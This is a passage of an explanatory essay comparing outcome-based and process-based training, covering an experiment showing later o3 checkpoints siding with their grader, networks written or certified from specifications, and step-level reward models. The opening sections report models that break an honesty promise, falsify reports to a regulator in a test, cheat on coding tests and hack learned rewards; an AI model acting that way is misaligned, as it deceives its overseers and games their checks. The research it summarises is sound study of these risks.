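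Their first attempts failed in an instructive way. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style, because it inferred that the leadership would want to follow European law. A belief about one authority had leaked into its beliefs about another. The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other and trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader G prefers some feature f and the developer D prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, they swap preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

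R(G prefers f, D opposes f) − R(G opposes f, D prefers f)

A positive number means the model agrees with the grader. The features were mostly trivial choices of Python coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option is better.

To check the method, the team first trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three correctly. On the other three sets of tasks, it slightly favoured the grader for the model trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the result means the method isn't a perfect detector.

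They then applied it to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved from early to late in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader. If the later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

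In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. After reading that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. After reading that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so its behaviour changed only when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. This suggests that its honesty depended on what it thought would earn reward. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

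Højmark and colleagues also looked at models that others had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, followed the grader far more than the original did, and the average gap on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Learning to cheat need not make a model follow the grader, since it could instead learn a fixed trick such as marking every difficult test as one to skip.

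These results are the best evidence so far that training on outcomes can produce a model that pursues them, but it doesn't always happen. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the finding with Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the o3 run may have been unusual. The experiment also can't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further changes to its weights.

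This also applies when training rewards only a reviewer's approval of each step, not final results. The model could learn to reason well or to pursue the reviewer's approval. Under step feedback, a reward-seeking model would seek approval of single steps, which may be much safer than seeking money or test scores. But that feedback doesn't ensure that the model cares about good reasoning.

### The same weights from two origins

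Suppose two digit readers have the same 13,002 numbers. Gradient descent produced one, and an engineer wrote the other by hand, recording her reason for every number in a notebook. Such a coincidence is absurdly unlikely with 13,002 numbers, though people have written smaller networks by hand. It is easy to arrange in the fathom network. If gradient descent starts from the engineer's weights, 2 and 3, the loss is already zero, so every gradient is zero and training leaves the weights unchanged. Those two weights are then both her design and the result of a completed training run.

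The two digit readers give the same answer to every picture, including ones nobody has tried. If one misreads a smudged 7 as a 1, so does the other. A bank that used them to read cheques would face the same risk from each. So where a network's weights came from cannot settle whether it is safe. Yet only the engineer's reader meets Ought's requirement that someone constructed each component of a good system "based on arguments that it will fulfill that role well". Gradient descent produced the other reader without such arguments.

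Those arguments matter because they are evidence. The engineer might write in the notebook that a certain neuron detects a horizontal edge near the top of the picture, and a colleague can check the claim against the weights. For the trained network, people have its scores on the training pictures and some knowledge of the pressures that shaped it. Once someone notices that the weights match, all of this evidence applies to both networks. The notebook explains both equally well, and if the engineer got a sign wrong, it is wrong about both.

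A network written by hand isn't always more reassuring than a trained one, either. A dishonest engineer could add a few weights that make it read a 1 as a 9 whenever a small dot appears in the corner of the cheque, and leave them out of the notebook. Gradient descent on ordinary pictures would be very unlikely to produce that flaw.

Nobody has a notebook for today's large models, so a model's history is a large part of the evidence people have. If a model has had a long run of reinforcement learning against an automatic grader, the o3 results are a reason to suspect that it cares about graders, even before anyone has looked inside. That suspicion should count for less as people learn more about what the weights do. If they understood the weights completely, knowing the model's history would not help them further in predicting its behavior.

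## Networks built from separate parts or written from a specification

In November 2026, several groups of researchers had language models write the weights of small neural networks from a description of the task, without any training. The language models could also explain what the parts of these networks were for. This is about as far from end-to-end training as anyone has gone. Less drastic methods still use gradient descent but don't let a single overall score determine every weight.

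### Training the parts separately

The smallest change to ordinary training is to train each part on its own task and then connect the parts, as Ought proposed for answering questions. Gradient descent still sets every weight, but each part has its own loss. In the fathom network, the engineer could train the first layer on pairs of fathoms and yards and the second on pairs of yards and feet. Each layer would then have its own role, and anyone could test it separately.

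Each layer keeps its role when the layers are joined, but it also keeps its errors. Suppose the first layer ends up at 1.9 instead of 2 because of sloppy measurements in its training data. The joined network then turns one fathom into 1.9 × 3 = 5.7 feet. If the engineer trains the second layer further on the final answers, it will settle at about 3.16 and the network will be right again. But the second layer will no longer hold the number of feet in a yard, because it now includes a correction for the first layer's mistake. Anyone who later repairs the first layer will make the network's answers wrong again.

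Freezing the modules prevents this. DeepMind's Flamingo, a 2022 model that answers questions about pictures, joined a vision network to a language model. Its developers trained both in advance, then froze them and trained only the new connecting layers on the combined task. Results got worse when they also trained the language model, so tuning everything together does not always work better. However, the frozen modules were themselves large networks trained end to end. People could check what each module did as a whole but not how it did it.

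A developer can also give every layer its own loss. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which trains each layer to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to fake ones, without any correction from later layers. For handwritten digits, each example is a picture with a label marked along its edge, and the example is real if the label is correct and fake if it is wrong.

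This makes the training local but doesn't give each layer its own role. The method gives every layer the whole network's task, telling right labels from wrong ones, and nobody has decided what the first layer in particular should compute.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model gives one layer a prescribed job. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020, and one of their tasks was to identify birds in photographs. One part of the network turns the photograph into a list of attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Another part names the species from that list alone. Because people had labelled the attributes in the training pictures, developers can train the whole network on two losses at once:

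L = L_species + λ · L_concepts

λ sets how much the attributes count in training, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary end-to-end training. Developers can also train the two parts separately, so that the species loss never reaches the attribute layer. Either way, gradient descent sets the weights, but people choose what one layer should output. A birdwatcher who sees that the network has the beak wrong can correct the value for that attribute and get a new answer.

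However, a number can carry information that its label doesn't describe. Suppose two species both have red heads, and one output is supposed to be the probability that the bird has a red head. If the layer outputs 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other, both numbers indicate a red head and the concept loss is low. But the next part of the network can separate the species by checking whether the number is above 0.94. Training on both losses together favours such differences because they lower L_species.

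Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept layers carry such extra information, and that the natural remedies did not fully stop the leak. It can happen even without joint training. A network may give higher numbers to birds that look more typical, and a species part trained on those numbers can learn to use the difference. Training the species part on people's yes-or-no labels instead prevents this, but it reduced accuracy in the bird experiments.

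So people can still confirm that the red-head output detects red heads, but it may also do something else that nobody named. All the layers before the bottleneck are as hard to interpret as those in any other network.

### Rules compiled into weights

People can do without gradient descent if they already know the rules. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives a recipe for turning rules about whole numbers into weights. It uses relu(z) = max(0, z), which most modern networks use in place of the squeezing function from the digit reader. Two such neurons can test whether a whole number f is at least c:

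relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

For c = 3, this gives 0 − 0 = 0 when f is 2, 1 − 0 = 1 when f is 3, and 3 − 2 = 1 when f is 5. If g₁ and g₂ are the results of two such tests, then relu(g₁ + g₂ − 1) is 1 only when both tests succeed. A large weight from this neuron to the output "drive" implements a rule such as "drive if the tank holds at least 3 litres and at least 2 passengers are waiting". The network follows the rule exactly, and each neuron's function can be described in a few words.

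Tracr, a compiler from 2023, automatically translates programs into transformer weights. A person writes the program in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. For example, to find what fraction of the letters so far are x's, one layer can mark each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and the next layer can average the marks. ALTA, a later compiler, adds loops. It has also been used to study tasks for which a compiled solution exists but training doesn't find it.

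Compiling a program into a network preserves the role of every component, because the compiler builds that role in. But someone must have the program first, and a person with a working program seldom needs a network that does the same thing. Compiled networks are mainly useful for testing interpretability tools, since researchers know in advance what the tools should find.

### Weights written by a language model

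A language model can write a network in place of a programmer. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) named this practice in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November. The MIT researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write networks for three miniature Atari games, each in one reply and without practice games. Maier (2026) collects the scores in *Weight-Space Programming*. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the written network averaged 517.4 points. A network trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, averaged 25.3. In Seaquest, the trained network scored higher, 88.9 to 53.1.

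Maier stresses that Astra first designed a program (work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and then turned it into weights. The natural comparison was therefore with the same strategy written as ordinary code, but the MIT post did not make that comparison. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) made part of it and found that models could write a strategy for such games as code before they could write it as weights.

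*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) compared neural networks with Python programs, both produced by language models, on 20 unpublished games so that no model could remember a solution. Each language model read a game's source code and had to produce a player for levels it had not seen. When Lehmann fixed the network's design, the best model's networks succeeded in 56% of attempts at new levels, while the four strongest models' Python programs succeeded in 97% to 100%. When the models could design their own networks, the same four reached 68% to 90%.

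These self-designed networks look very different from trained ones. On average, 93% of their parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls them "programs in network form". He also tested whether the named parts did their stated jobs in five of the strong networks with the fixed design. He wrote down what should happen if he disabled each part, then disabled it, and confirmed 14 of 17 predictions. Zeroing the channels that one model had called a "flood fill", which spreads information across the board, cut that network's success from 97% to 0. These results are good evidence that most of the parts do their stated jobs, though an engineer would want fewer than three wrong predictions out of 17.

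Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, tested readability in another way. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote small transformers for 13 exact tasks, such as multiplication and sorting, and all of them reached 100% accuracy on new examples. To find the greatest common divisor, the network repeatedly replaces two numbers with their difference and the smaller number, so 12 and 18 become 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6. The model then described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description alone. The rebuilt networks also reached 100% and had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with about 2,000 times as many for networks that a session built without a description.

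A network that can be described in 200 words is a strong candidate for being process-based in the structural sense, although the reader of the description was another copy of the agent that wrote it, and people might find such descriptions harder to use. But Mehta and colleagues also showed the agent each version's accuracy on 200 examples, and it revised the weights 30 to 50 times to raise that number. It had to give an understandable reason for each change, which ordinary training doesn't require, but the score still influenced which ideas lasted.

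### Spec2Weights

In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) sought proof instead of a score. They gave a language model a plain-language specification and a fixed network design, and it wrote a short Python program that set every weight without using data or gradient steps. The researchers then tried to certify each network by proving that its output matches the specification for every input in a stated domain.

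The researchers certified 12 of 15 networks as exact. Another, for income tax, is proven never to be off by more than $1.90 for incomes up to $2 million. The other two decode noisy signals and detect motion in noisy pictures, where no exact answer exists, so the researchers compared them with the best possible guesses.

Some domains are small enough to check every possible input. A network that does arithmetic on small binary numbers has 327,680 possible inputs, and checking them took 4.5 seconds. The network that checks 16-digit card numbers has 10¹⁶, too many to test one by one. But its neurons only add up contributions from the digits, and many card numbers produce the same sums. Going through the positions one at a time and merging cases with the same sums left only 145 cases to track, and this covered all 10¹⁶ numbers in about a tenth of a second.

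The most instructive network finds shortest paths. Its input is a map of places joined by roads, each with a whole-number length from 1 to 5, and its output is every place's distance from a starting point. It has 177 weights, of which 11 are not zero. Each place v holds a number c(v), its "closeness", which begins at 4,096 for the start and 0 everywhere else. In each round, every place looks at its neighbours u, subtracts the length w of the connecting road from each neighbour's closeness, and takes the best result:

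m(v) = max over neighbours u of (c(u) − w)

It then updates its own closeness to

relu(c) + relu(m − c)

which equals whichever of c and m is larger. At the end, the network outputs 4,096 − c(v) as the distance.

Suppose three places, A, B and C, are joined by roads of length 5 from A to B, 2 from A to C and 1 from C to B. With A as the starting point, the first round gives B a closeness of 4,096 − 5 = 4,091 and C a closeness of 4,096 − 2 = 4,094. In the second round, the route through C raises B's closeness to 4,094 − 1 = 4,093. The output distances from A are 4,096 − 4,093 = 3 for B and 4,096 − 4,094 = 2 for C, both correct.

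The proof has two parts. First, a computer checked that the update gives the larger of c and m for every pair of whole numbers that can occur, about 17 million pairs. The second part is by induction. If after t rounds every closeness is right for the best path with at most t roads, then taking the larger value makes it right for the best path with at most t + 1 roads after the next round. Every place uses the same 11 weights in every round, so the proof covers maps of any size, as long as the number of rounds is at least the number of places minus one.

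The same argument shows where the network fails. Closeness can't fall below 0, so the output can't exceed 4,096. The network is right about a place at distance 4,096 but still outputs 4,096 for a place at 4,097. On a long line of places joined by roads of length 5, the first wrong answer should be at place number 820, at distance 4,100. The researchers wrote down this prediction before running the network, and the first error appeared there. The network had earlier passed every test on maps of up to 200 places. With roads no longer than 5, no distance on such a map can exceed 995, so those tests could not have found the limit.

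The proof also has to cover the computer's rounding. The common 32-bit format represents whole numbers up to 16,777,216 exactly, and no sum in this network is larger than 8,197, so the sums are exact. In a 16-bit format, which many AI systems use for speed, numbers above 2,048 go up in steps of 2 or more, so the first subtraction, 4,096 − 5 = 4,091, gets rounded. With roads of length 5, the network is then wrong from the first place onwards.

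To test whether the 15 networks had succeeded by luck, the researchers generated 30 new specifications with random details, such as invented check-digit schemes and calendars with five-day weeks. A fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a network for each and had to submit it without testing it. The researchers certified 25 of the 30 first submissions as exact. The other five computed tax schedules and were within 11 cents of the true tax at every whole dollar up to $2 million. Networks written by an open model with 27 billion parameters passed the same checks on 23 of the 30 specifications, or 25 when the model could think for longer and fix programs that crashed. Both models had surely seen check digits and calendars before, so these results show only that they can handle new instances of familiar kinds of problem.

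Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained the same designs by gradient descent. On card numbers, accuracy never rose above chance (about 50%), even with more than 10 million examples. Knowing any 15 of the 16 digits doesn't help predict whether a random number is valid. A network that has learned most of the rule may therefore score no better than one that has learned none of it, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. On Sudoku grids, training reached 100%. The comparison with the language model is uneven, because the language model could read the rule and gradient descent had only examples. Still, the card numbers are an example of a task that people can specify completely but that feedback on results fails to teach.

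### What the certificates depend on

Outside its domain, a certified network gives wrong answers without warning. The calendar network names a weekday for dates that don't exist, and the gene finder treats unknown letters as "not in a gene". Such failures are often easy to guard against, for instance by flagging any distance of exactly 4,096, but somebody has to add the guard and keep it attached to the network.

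A certificate is also only as good as the specification. The researchers could certify a network that follows an outdated tax schedule as easily as one that follows the current schedule. Many tasks also have no exact specification. Nobody can write down which of all possible pictures show a 7, so a digit reader can't be certified this way. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 write all 5,994 weights of a digit reader, and it resorted to hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning. The agent in Mehta and colleagues' experiments did much the same on language tasks. To judge whether a film review is positive, it wrote 1,515 word patterns and a rule that reverses praise after a word like "not". The method is readable but crude. On deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the agent's networks did worse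 than always giving the most common answer.

The networks are also tiny. The largest that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified, which detects check in chess, has 194,618 weights, only 2,337 of them nonzero. None of their networks is a transformer. Certifying them takes little computation because, unlike a trained network's weights, theirs are mostly zeros and small whole numbers (a later section covers proofs about trained networks). In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found that language models could write small control networks from scratch but lacked the precision to repair or compress large language models without serious damage elsewhere.

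How the author was trained matters surprisingly little for a certified network. Claude's own weights came from gradient descent, so one could say that the outcome-based part has only moved from the network to its author, but the network is still checked against its specification. When Claude wrote one constant of the calendar network from memory as 4 instead of 5, every date was wrong by a day, and the check exposed the error at once. Even a dishonest author could not hide a trigger like the dot on the cheque, because the proof covers every input in the domain. But the checker has to be trustworthy. In the experiment with 30 new specifications, a session of the same model family, directed by a person, had written the scoring program and the reference solutions, so a misunderstanding common to all of them could have gone undetected. Where there is no specification to check against, people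 have to rely much more on the author's explanation.

### Why separate parts lose ground

The fathom network with 3.16 in its second layer shows the basic problem for all these methods. Someone who looks only at final answers will prefer 3.16 to 3. Ought calls outcome-based optimisation an "attractor", meaning a state that systems drift towards.

The drift can happen without gradient descent. Gross had language models write control networks for small simulated worlds, then used a program called a model checker to compute the probability that each network would meet a safety requirement, such as keeping a reserve of fuel. In one run, the language model edited its network to match more of the best actions in a dataset. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network no longer met the requirement. One round of feedback from the model checker fixed this. Tuning to the agreement metric caused the failure,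 and the network recovered only because the procedure included a separate check that it had to pass regardless of its agreement score.

Reinforcement learning did more damage to the networks in Lehmann's study. Further training with standard PPO cut their success on new levels from 50% to 1%, and a random change as large as PPO's first update did about as much harm. These results rest mainly on three or four games. They suggest that a developer who wants more performance from a written network would have to rewrite it or replace it with a trained one, rather than tune it a little and accept parts with slightly less distinct roles. The language models' own designs did no better when trained from scratch, succeeding in about 1% of attempts, which fits Glasmachers' argument that gradient descent can break down on modular designs.

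The history of vision and language processing supports Ought's claim that end-to-end networks displaced structured systems. Until 2012, the leading systems for recognising objects in photographs fed hand-designed features, such as summaries of the edges in each patch, into a trained classifier. That year a deep network called AlexNet won the main competition. Its top five labels left out the correct one for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Machine translation systems used to combine a table of phrases, a model of word order and a model of fluent text, each built separately. When Google replaced its version with a single network in 2016, human raters found about 60% fewer errors on several language pairs. The same shift may be happening in driving, where Tesla's release notes for its 2024 software describe one end-to-end network replacing more than 300,000 lines of code.

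The old systems were not purely process-based, though. Researchers kept the hand-designed features that did well on benchmarks, and they tuned the balance between the parts of a translation system to improve its output. In 2019, researchers found that the language model BERT had developed some of the old structure without being designed to. Its layers roughly followed the order of the hand-built pipeline, handling grammar earlier than meaning.

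Ought hoped that its rule against changes that blur a component's role would make process-based systems an attractor too. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this attractor is much weaker than the outcome-based one, partly because it works only within a single system and doesn't affect competitors' systems. The commenter's objection that maintainers would never add such a rule is hard to answer. Mehta and colleagues did add one, instructing their agent that "A small improvement that adds ugly complexity is not worth it." But they were researching interpretability and wanted readable networks. A company whose customers compare accuracy has less reason to keep such a rule.

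The same commenter's hope for reuse across products has partly come true, since most companies now build on a language model someone else trained. Reuse keeps the boundaries between large parts stable but doesn't help with what is inside them.

Parts with clear roles can also be easier to update. Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* describes a language model in which tables of text statistics make up over 97% of the stored bytes. A program written by another language model filled in the tables, and gradient descent trained only the remaining network, of 103 million parameters. A separate layer holds new facts. After 10,000 facts were added, the model answered 99.9% of the questions about them correctly, and 98.2% of unrelated answers stayed the same. With ordinary further training instead, the model recalled at most 36.3% of the new facts, and its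 general ability to predict text was ruined. If customers care about keeping a system up to date, developers have a commercial reason to leave some parts separate, though the network that uses the tables is as opaque as any other.

Stuhlmüller and Byun think the world would be "in good shape" if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transforms the economy. In 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, they judged that such systems were still ahead, because most software used little machine learning.

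Another reader doubted that modular systems would be safer even if they survived. This reader expected that knowing a system had been optimised for a certain result in a certain environment would make its failures easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. Inputs that break a neural network are also easier to find automatically. So people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the desired result than designing and improving the parts.

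The point about complexity is fair. Each network in *Spec2Weights* follows one short rule, and the paper gives no evidence that checking would still take little computation if a thousand such networks interacted. But knowing what a system was optimised for is less informative than this reader supposed. Researchers could not tell from the late o3 checkpoint's training reward that its honesty would depend on what it believed about its grader, and they needed an elaborate experiment to find out. Searching for bad inputs also has limits, even on tiny networks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately broke their certified networks by changing one weight at a time. Testing each version on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 faulty ones, while the exact checks caught them all.

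## Supervising written reasoning steps

People can read what a large language model writes, even though they cannot yet write its weights by hand or certify them against a specification. If the model writes out its reasoning line by line, people can grade each line as well as the answer. Experiments at DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 suggested that this could lead to sounder reasoning and, with enough labels, more correct answers. By 2025, however, developers were training reasoning models mainly on whether the final answer was correct.

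### How a reward model learns to grade

Training a language model takes far more grades than people can give, so developers train a reward model to predict them. An outcome-supervised reward model learns from labels that depend only on the final answer, and a process-supervised one learns from labels that people give to each reasoning step.

The two kinds of label can differ even for a very short solution. This is how they come out for the face-mask solution from Uesato and colleagues, with its "2 days in a day":

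| Line of the solution | Label from the final answer | Label from an annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | Correct | Correct |
| There are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12 masks | Correct | Incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | Correct | Incorrect |

The annotator's last label is "incorrect" because it covers all the steps so far. If the model had instead reasoned properly but made an arithmetic mistake in the second line, writing 6 × 2 = 14, the annotator's labels would stay the same. The labels from the final answer would all change to "incorrect", even for the correct first line.

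A reward model can still learn something about individual steps from such crude labels, because good steps appear more often in solutions that reach the correct answer. But it has to infer where each failed solution went wrong. This is hardest on difficult problems, where most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so another failure adds little information.

Developers can use a finished reward model to pick the highest-scoring of many solutions written by a language model, which leaves the language model unchanged. They can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which gives the language model many chances to find the reward model's errors.

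### The comparison on grade-school maths

Uesato and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model. The most process-based version learned to imitate human solutions. The most outcome-based version was given five worked examples, generated its own solutions and was trained on those that ended in the right answer. Each version then attempted every test problem 96 times, and the researchers used its most common answer as its final one.

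The process-based and outcome-based models did about equally well on final answers, getting 22.3% and 23.5% wrong. But among solutions with correct answers, annotators found a mistake in the reasoning of 11.4% of the process-based model's and 19.8% of the outcome-based model's. These figures are noisy because annotators often disagreed, but the outcome-based model has the higher rate whether a mistake counts only when both annotators saw it (7.9% against 4.8%) or when at least one did (31.7% against 18.0%). The outcome-based model needed much less supervision, though, because an answer takes one to four tokens (fragments of text) and a written solution takes hundreds.

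Reasoning errors fell further, from 11.4% to 3.5%, when a process-supervised reward model helped choose among the imitating model's 96 solutions. An outcome-supervised reward model did nearly as well, at 4.4%, which is odd because it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its scores matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time.

The paper's explanation is that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, so the reward model learned the easier skill. The outcome-based model could then learn this skill from the reward model. Training it on the reward model's scores, rather than directly on whether its answers were right, cut its reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%.

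Uesato and colleagues rightly warn against expecting this everywhere. In maths, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a grader that learns to predict right answers also learns to give right steps high scores. In a customer-service chat, flattery may well lead to a high satisfaction rating, and a grader that learns to predict ratings would then learn to give flattery high scores.

### OpenAI's larger test

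The following year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. It started from GPT-4, before any reinforcement learning, and used competition problems from the MATH dataset. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step in each solution. OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K.

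The researchers mostly showed the labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly, since the reward model must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In a smaller experiment, one label on a solution chosen this way was about as useful as 2.6 labels on solutions chosen without this selection.

The process-supervised reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the score of a whole solution is the product of these:

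score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a solution has ten steps rated 0.98 each, its score is the product of those ratings, about 0.82. If one step is rated 0.3 instead, the score falls to about 0.25, so a single doubtful step can greatly lower the score of a long solution.

One model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model selected the solution it scored highest. The process-supervised reward model selected a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from science and maths exams too recent for the model to have seen, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, it did so 72.9% of the time. On the same exam questions, the outcome-supervised reward model selected a solution with the right answer 63.8% of the time, and taking the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time.

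The two large reward models had trained on different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the labels. The team therefore ran a smaller comparison in which the solutions were identical and only the labels differed. People could not have labelled enough steps, so the large process-supervised reward model supplied the labels. Models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. The results also suggested that Uesato and colleagues had found no difference in final answers because a small amount of step feedback does about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, and the advantage appears only as the amount of step feedback grows.

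Safer methods often make a system perform worse, and AI safety researchers call this loss of performance an alignment tax. If the loss is large, companies under competitive pressure won't use the safer method. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision has a *negative* alignment tax, because it is safer and performs better. OpenAI added the qualification "at least in the math domain" when it announced the result.

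Even in maths, the experiment supports only part of this. It shows that a reward model trained on step labels is better at picking solutions with right answers than one trained on final answers. The researchers chose not to train the model that wrote the solutions against either reward model, so they could not see whether it would learn to write flawed solutions that scored well. They also judged the chosen solutions only by their final answers and did not report how often the reasoning behind a right answer was wrong, which Uesato and colleagues had measured.

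### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with large-scale reinforcement learning and chose to reward its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose reward depended on whether its final answer matched the known one or its code passed a set of tests. An equally weighted reward covered format, such as putting the reasoning between the right tags, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. On a 2024 American maths competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

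They had tried process-supervised reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, since models may label steps badly and people can't label enough of them. Third, using a learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the grader to keep up takes computing power and complicates the rest of training.

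This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result. DeepSeek also found that step graders were good at ranking finished solutions, which was all that Lightman and colleagues had tested. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions selects to some extent for the grader's mistakes, but a long run of reinforcement learning selects for them far more strongly.

DeepSeek's third reason counts against Ought's argument for supervising steps, which was that outcome scores can be gamed. In competition maths, the outcome check is harder to fool than the step grader, because the check is a few lines of code that compare two answers, while the grader is a large neural network with weaknesses that nobody has mapped. Uesato and colleagues had already sensibly suggested using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process feedback elsewhere. DeepSeek's experience fits this rule.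 For general requests, where no such check exists, the company had to use learned reward models, and it used the preference-based ones only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

Rewarding only answers also had drawbacks. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This slightly reduced performance, so making the reasoning more readable carried a small alignment tax.

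### Whether step feedback is needed at all

DeepSeek succeeded even though one bit of feedback at the end of a long solution contains little information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from a total score for the whole solution is not fundamentally harder than learning from a score for each step.

A learner who sees many solutions with only a total score for each can look for step scores that add up to the totals. Similarly, if three shopping receipts show only that bread and milk cost 5, bread and eggs cost 6, and milk and eggs cost 7, then bread must cost 2, milk 3 and eggs 4. The learner uses ordinary least squares, choosing the step-scoring function r̂ that minimizes the squared gap between predicted and actual totals.

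The theorem bounds how wrong r̂ can be about the average total of a new model, which may behave differently from the one that produced the data:

error ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored solutions, |R| is the number of scoring functions being considered, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C measures coverage. For each situation and step, we take the ratio of how often the new model gets into that situation and takes that step to how often the old model did, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the new model keeps doing things that the old one almost never did, C is large and the data is of little use.

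"Not fundamentally harder" here means "up to polynomial factors" in H. Under this bound, solutions with ten times as many steps could need a thousand times as much data. The bound does rule out exponential growth, which would be much worse.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The total has to be the sum of the step scores, and the true scoring function has to be among the candidates. Coverage also has to be good at the level of single steps, which is reasonable for a robot that can reach the same position by many routes. But a language model's situation is the entire text so far, so two solutions never share a situation again once they diverge. Jia and colleagues note, in discussing a related method, that coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of whole solutions. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to write each step of a 10-step solution, C is at least 2¹⁰, or about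 1,000. For 100 steps, C is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is so large that the theorem, though still true, guarantees almost nothing.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies this harder case and reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, so the final result's evidence about an early step shrinks exponentially. For example, if a chip factory has 50 stages, tests only finished wafers, and preserves 85% of the signal at each stage, 10,000 tested wafers are enough to trace faults back about 47 stages. By the same formula, going back twice as far would take about 20 million wafers.

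Emadi also questions the assumption that the value of a chain of reasoning is the sum of the values of its steps. One false step invalidates a proof. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, 99 will be right on average, which gives a high sum, but the probability that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

R1-Zero learned from outcomes alone even though its solutions could run to tens of thousands of tokens, so the exponential barrier evidently didn't stop it. Two plausible reasons are that it started from a model that already solved some of the problems and that it learned to go back and correct itself. When later steps repair a bad early step, the early step has little effect on the answer, so it is hard to detect from the answer alone. Missing it matters little to a developer who wants only right answers, but more to one who wants every step to be sound.

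Neither result settles the safety question, because both concern how much data a learner needs to identify good steps. Jia and colleagues assume that the total score equals the sum of the steps' values. Under that assumption, the face-mask solution would get less than full marks. An answer checker gives it full marks, and no amount of data would correct that error.

### Step labels that come from outcomes

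Researchers who still wanted step graders needed labels that didn't depend on paying people. In the usual method, which the 2024 system Math-Shepherd made popular, a model finishes the solution several times, starting just after the step being graded. If five of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 5/8. A binary version labels the step "correct" if any attempt succeeds and "incorrect" if none do.

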